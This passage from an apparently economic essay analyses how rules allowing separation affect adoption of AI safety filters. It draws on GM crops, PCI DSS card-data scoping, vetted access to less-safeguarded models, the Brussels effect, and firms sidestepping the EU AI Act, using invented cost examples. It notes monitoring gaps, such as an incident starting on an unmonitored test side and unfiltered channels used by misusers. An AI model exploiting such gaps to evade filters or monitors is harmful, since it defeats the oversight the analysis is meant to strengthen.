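In the crop models, farmers adopt the technology that people fear, and the rules protect those who avoid it. With AI safety tools, the technology being adopted is the safeguard. Unfiltered AI use therefore corresponds to the GM crop, because it can do damage across the boundary, and filtered use corresponds to the crop kept separate from it. A rule that shrinks the GM area corresponds to a rule that makes unfiltered use more expensive, which increases adoption of the filter.

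A shopper who pays extra for maize without GM material gets what she wanted, whatever her neighbours eat, but a customer who chooses a filtered chatbot gets no protection from fraudsters who use unfiltered ones. The price that customers will pay for a filtered product therefore leaves out most of the social benefit, so if the market splits into filtered and unfiltered channels, the filtered one may be far too small.

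Compensation may work better for AI than for crops, because AI systems usually leave logs that sometimes let a victim identify the firm whose system did the damage. A firm that expects to owe compensation for harm that crosses its boundary has a reason to maintain that boundary, unless the firm has too little money to pay.

### Card payments

The payment-card industry has long had a rule that rewards firms for separating their systems. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. In *How do I reduce the scope of a PCI DSS assessment*, the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, strongly recommends isolating the systems that hold card data from the rest of the network, because this may reduce what an assessment covers. Firms can isolate these systems with, for example, firewalls or routers that restrict access.

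Suppose a retailer has 200 computers, 12 of which handle cards, and meeting the standard costs $1,000 a year for each computer in scope. Without separation, the bill is $200,000. If separating the card computers costs $40,000 a year, the total falls to $52,000. But the standard also covers systems connected to the card systems, so if 30 other computers need a connection, the total is $82,000. Counting connected systems gives the retailer a reason to cut connections it doesn't need, which lowers the bill and makes the boundary safer.

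Separation makes the standard affordable for the retailer but leaves most of its computers outside the standard. *Guidance PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation*, from the same council, describes a common pattern in which an intruder enters through a system that the firm considered out of scope and works through other systems towards the card data. It warns that segmentation is "not a silver bullet". According to *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, the council also recommends penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, to check that the separation works.

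Boundaries also weaken as technology changes. *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) explains that frequent changes in cloud networks make it harder for firms to work out what is in scope and keep it isolated. AI agents add to the difficulty because an agent with a browser and a set of passwords can carry data between systems that have no direct connection. OpenAI's July incident began on the unmonitored side of such a boundary, in the company's internal tests.

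A firm should count this risk as a cost of separating. In the invented example of the filter, separation saves $30,000 a year at one cent per request. If a failure that spread from the unfiltered side to the regulated data would cost the firm $1m, separation loses money on average once it raises the yearly chance of such a failure by more than three percentage points. A regulator that adapted the card rule to AI could require a filter or monitor on every agent that can reach the protected data, whichever department runs it.

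### Fewer safeguards for vetted customers

AI developers have started to separate customers by level of trust. Anthropic offers vetted users Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards than Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use. OpenAI blocks advanced hacking requests in the public version of GPT-6 Astra and announced in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The developers' policies work like segregation rules, although no law requires them.

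A developer can make the protected version standard and offer a less protected one only to certain customers. Suppose a developer earns $5m a year from security firms, which need its model to analyse attacks. A strict filter would prevent $3m of expected losses a year, after running costs, but it would also block the security firms' work and drive them away. If the developer has to treat all its customers alike, it is better off without the filter. If it can vet the security firms for $500,000 a year, and misuse of their version costs it another $200,000, filtering everyone else leaves it $2.3m a year better off than having no filter, so it adopts the filter.

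The arrangement depends on vetted access staying with vetted users. If stolen or shared accounts cost the developer more than $2.5m a year, it would go back to operating without a strict filter. The developer also bears only part of the harm, so it may vet less carefully than society would want. But unlike a GM farmer's neighbour, who never knows whose pollen is in the harvest, the developer knows who its vetted users are, so it can write penalties into their contracts and keep monitoring their use with the filter relaxed.

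Vetting a small customer costs about as much as vetting a large one, so the process favours large customers. If a check costs $2,000, a developer can justify it for a security firm that pays $50,000 a year but not for a student who pays $240. Researchers with small accounts must then use the strict version or apply for an exemption, which is slow, and some may turn to open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model cannot separate users this way once it has published the model, because criminals can download the same file as vetted users.

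When a developer exempts vetted users from its strict filter, its filtering looks almost complete by share of traffic, because those users send few of the requests. If the developer reports that the filter covers 98% of traffic, that figure doesn't show how well it chooses and monitors the users who send the other 2%.

### European versions and the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. She argues that the European market is too large for most international firms to leave, and that following the strictest rules everywhere is often cheaper for them than making separate versions. In the terms used here, K is high, so firms do not separate.

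For many AI safety tools K is low. Suppose a developer handles 1 billion requests a year, a fifth of them from Europe, and a filter costs a tenth of a cent per request. Filtering everything costs $1m a year. A switch that turns the filter on according to the customer's location costs $100,000 a year to maintain, so filtering only European requests costs $300,000 in total. Filtering everything would be cheaper only if the filter cost less than about a hundredth of a cent per request.

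A developer tests a model once, and the results apply wherever it sells that model. If a European rule requires a $3m test and the developer expects to earn more than that in Europe, it will pay for the test, and users elsewhere will get any resulting improvements. The EU's duty to evaluate the most capable models could therefore spread further than its duty on deployers to monitor high-risk uses. However, a developer may fix a fault only in the European version, or sell Europeans an older model that it has already tested.

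A developer can also delay entering the market. If the $3m cost of meeting the rule falls by 30% a year and the discount rate is 10%, as in the timing example, the developer enters at once only if it would earn at least $1.2m a year in Europe. A developer that would earn $600,000 a year waits 2.3 years. Until then, it neither releases in Europe nor runs a test to meet the rule.

In 2024, Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time concerned data protection, so the case is weak evidence about the AI Act. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, people and companies based in the EU could not use the multimodal models directly, but they could still use products that contained them.

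### Separation on paper

A firm can also arrange its business to fall outside a rule while doing much the same thing. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe how firms might do this under the AI Act. They focus on conduct that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. A firm might keep a system out of the Act's scope, fit it into an exemption or place it in a category with lighter duties.

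Yew and colleagues' examples for scope show how weak a boundary between jurisdictions can be. A firm could run its model outside the EU, have an employee there read the output and make the decision that affects people in Europe, and then argue that Europeans receive a human decision, not an AI output. The Act's drafters foresaw part of this, and the preamble extends the Act to foreign firms whose systems produce output intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues think the employee's role still leaves room for dispute. Having an employee make the decision may reduce the danger very little, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice.

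Using servers abroad may protect firms from local laws less than they expect. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. Yew and colleagues recount that the court refused to dismiss the case because the photographs came from Illinois residents.

The Act also exempts systems that firms develop solely for scientific research. A firm could place a project in its research division, knowing that some of the data or models may later be used in products. The exemption separates research systems from products, but the firm gains if that separation fails. Yew and colleagues give an example involving categories, a tool for schools. Education is a high-risk use with demanding duties, so a firm might market the tool as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

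Most of this is hypothesis, because Yew and colleagues had little evidence on how firms were responding to such a new law and drew on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate GM crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. These upper figures help show which firms would find avoidance attractive. Suppose compliance costs €400,000 once, equivalent to €40,000 a year at a 10% discount rate, and a firm can avoid the Act by paying an employee abroad €60,000 a year to review the model's decisions. Complying is cheaper for a firm with enough decisions to keep one reviewer busy, but a firm that needs a reviewer only one day a week can avoid the Act for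 €12,000 a year. This kind of avoidance should therefore appeal most to firms that use AI for few decisions, unless regulators define coverage by the people affected rather than by where the system runs.

### When separation widens adoption

Separation can lead firms to adopt a filter when they would otherwise give up the regulated business. Ten invented firms have the same traffic and filter costs as in the first example. Before safety costs, five of them earn $150,000 a year from regulated customers, three earn $80,000 and two earn $40,000. Under a whole-firm rule, any firm with regulated customers has to filter all its traffic. Firms that find this too expensive drop those customers, who then stop using AI.

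| Rule and cost of the filter | Firms that adopt | Depth at those firms | Share of all requests filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-firm rule, one cent | 5 of 10 | 100% | 53% |
| Separation allowed, one cent | 8 of 10 | 10% | 8% |
| Either rule, half a cent | 8 of 10 | 100% | 82% |

At one cent, the right to separate raises the share of firms that adopt from 50% to 80% and cuts the share of filtered requests from 53% to 8%. It also leads three more firms to serve regulated customers, with a filter. Separation is the better rule if nearly all the possible harm lies in the regulated requests and little can cross the boundary, as might be true of a bank's customer chatbot and its internal translation tool. If the other requests carry just as much possible harm, the whole-firm rule protects more people, even though fewer firms adopt.

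Determined misusers switch to whatever is unfiltered, so a boundary between two public products does little to stop them, but a boundary between vetted and unvetted customers can still work.

When filtering costs half a cent, the choice of rule doesn't affect the ten firms, because filtering everything has become the cheaper way to comply. It would affect a firm that had already built a boundary with low upkeep. A regulator could allow separation for a limited period, so that firms can filter only the regulated part while filters are expensive. If upkeep is $20,000 a year and the filter's cost falls by 30% a year, a two-year limit would bring firm-wide filtering forward by three years.
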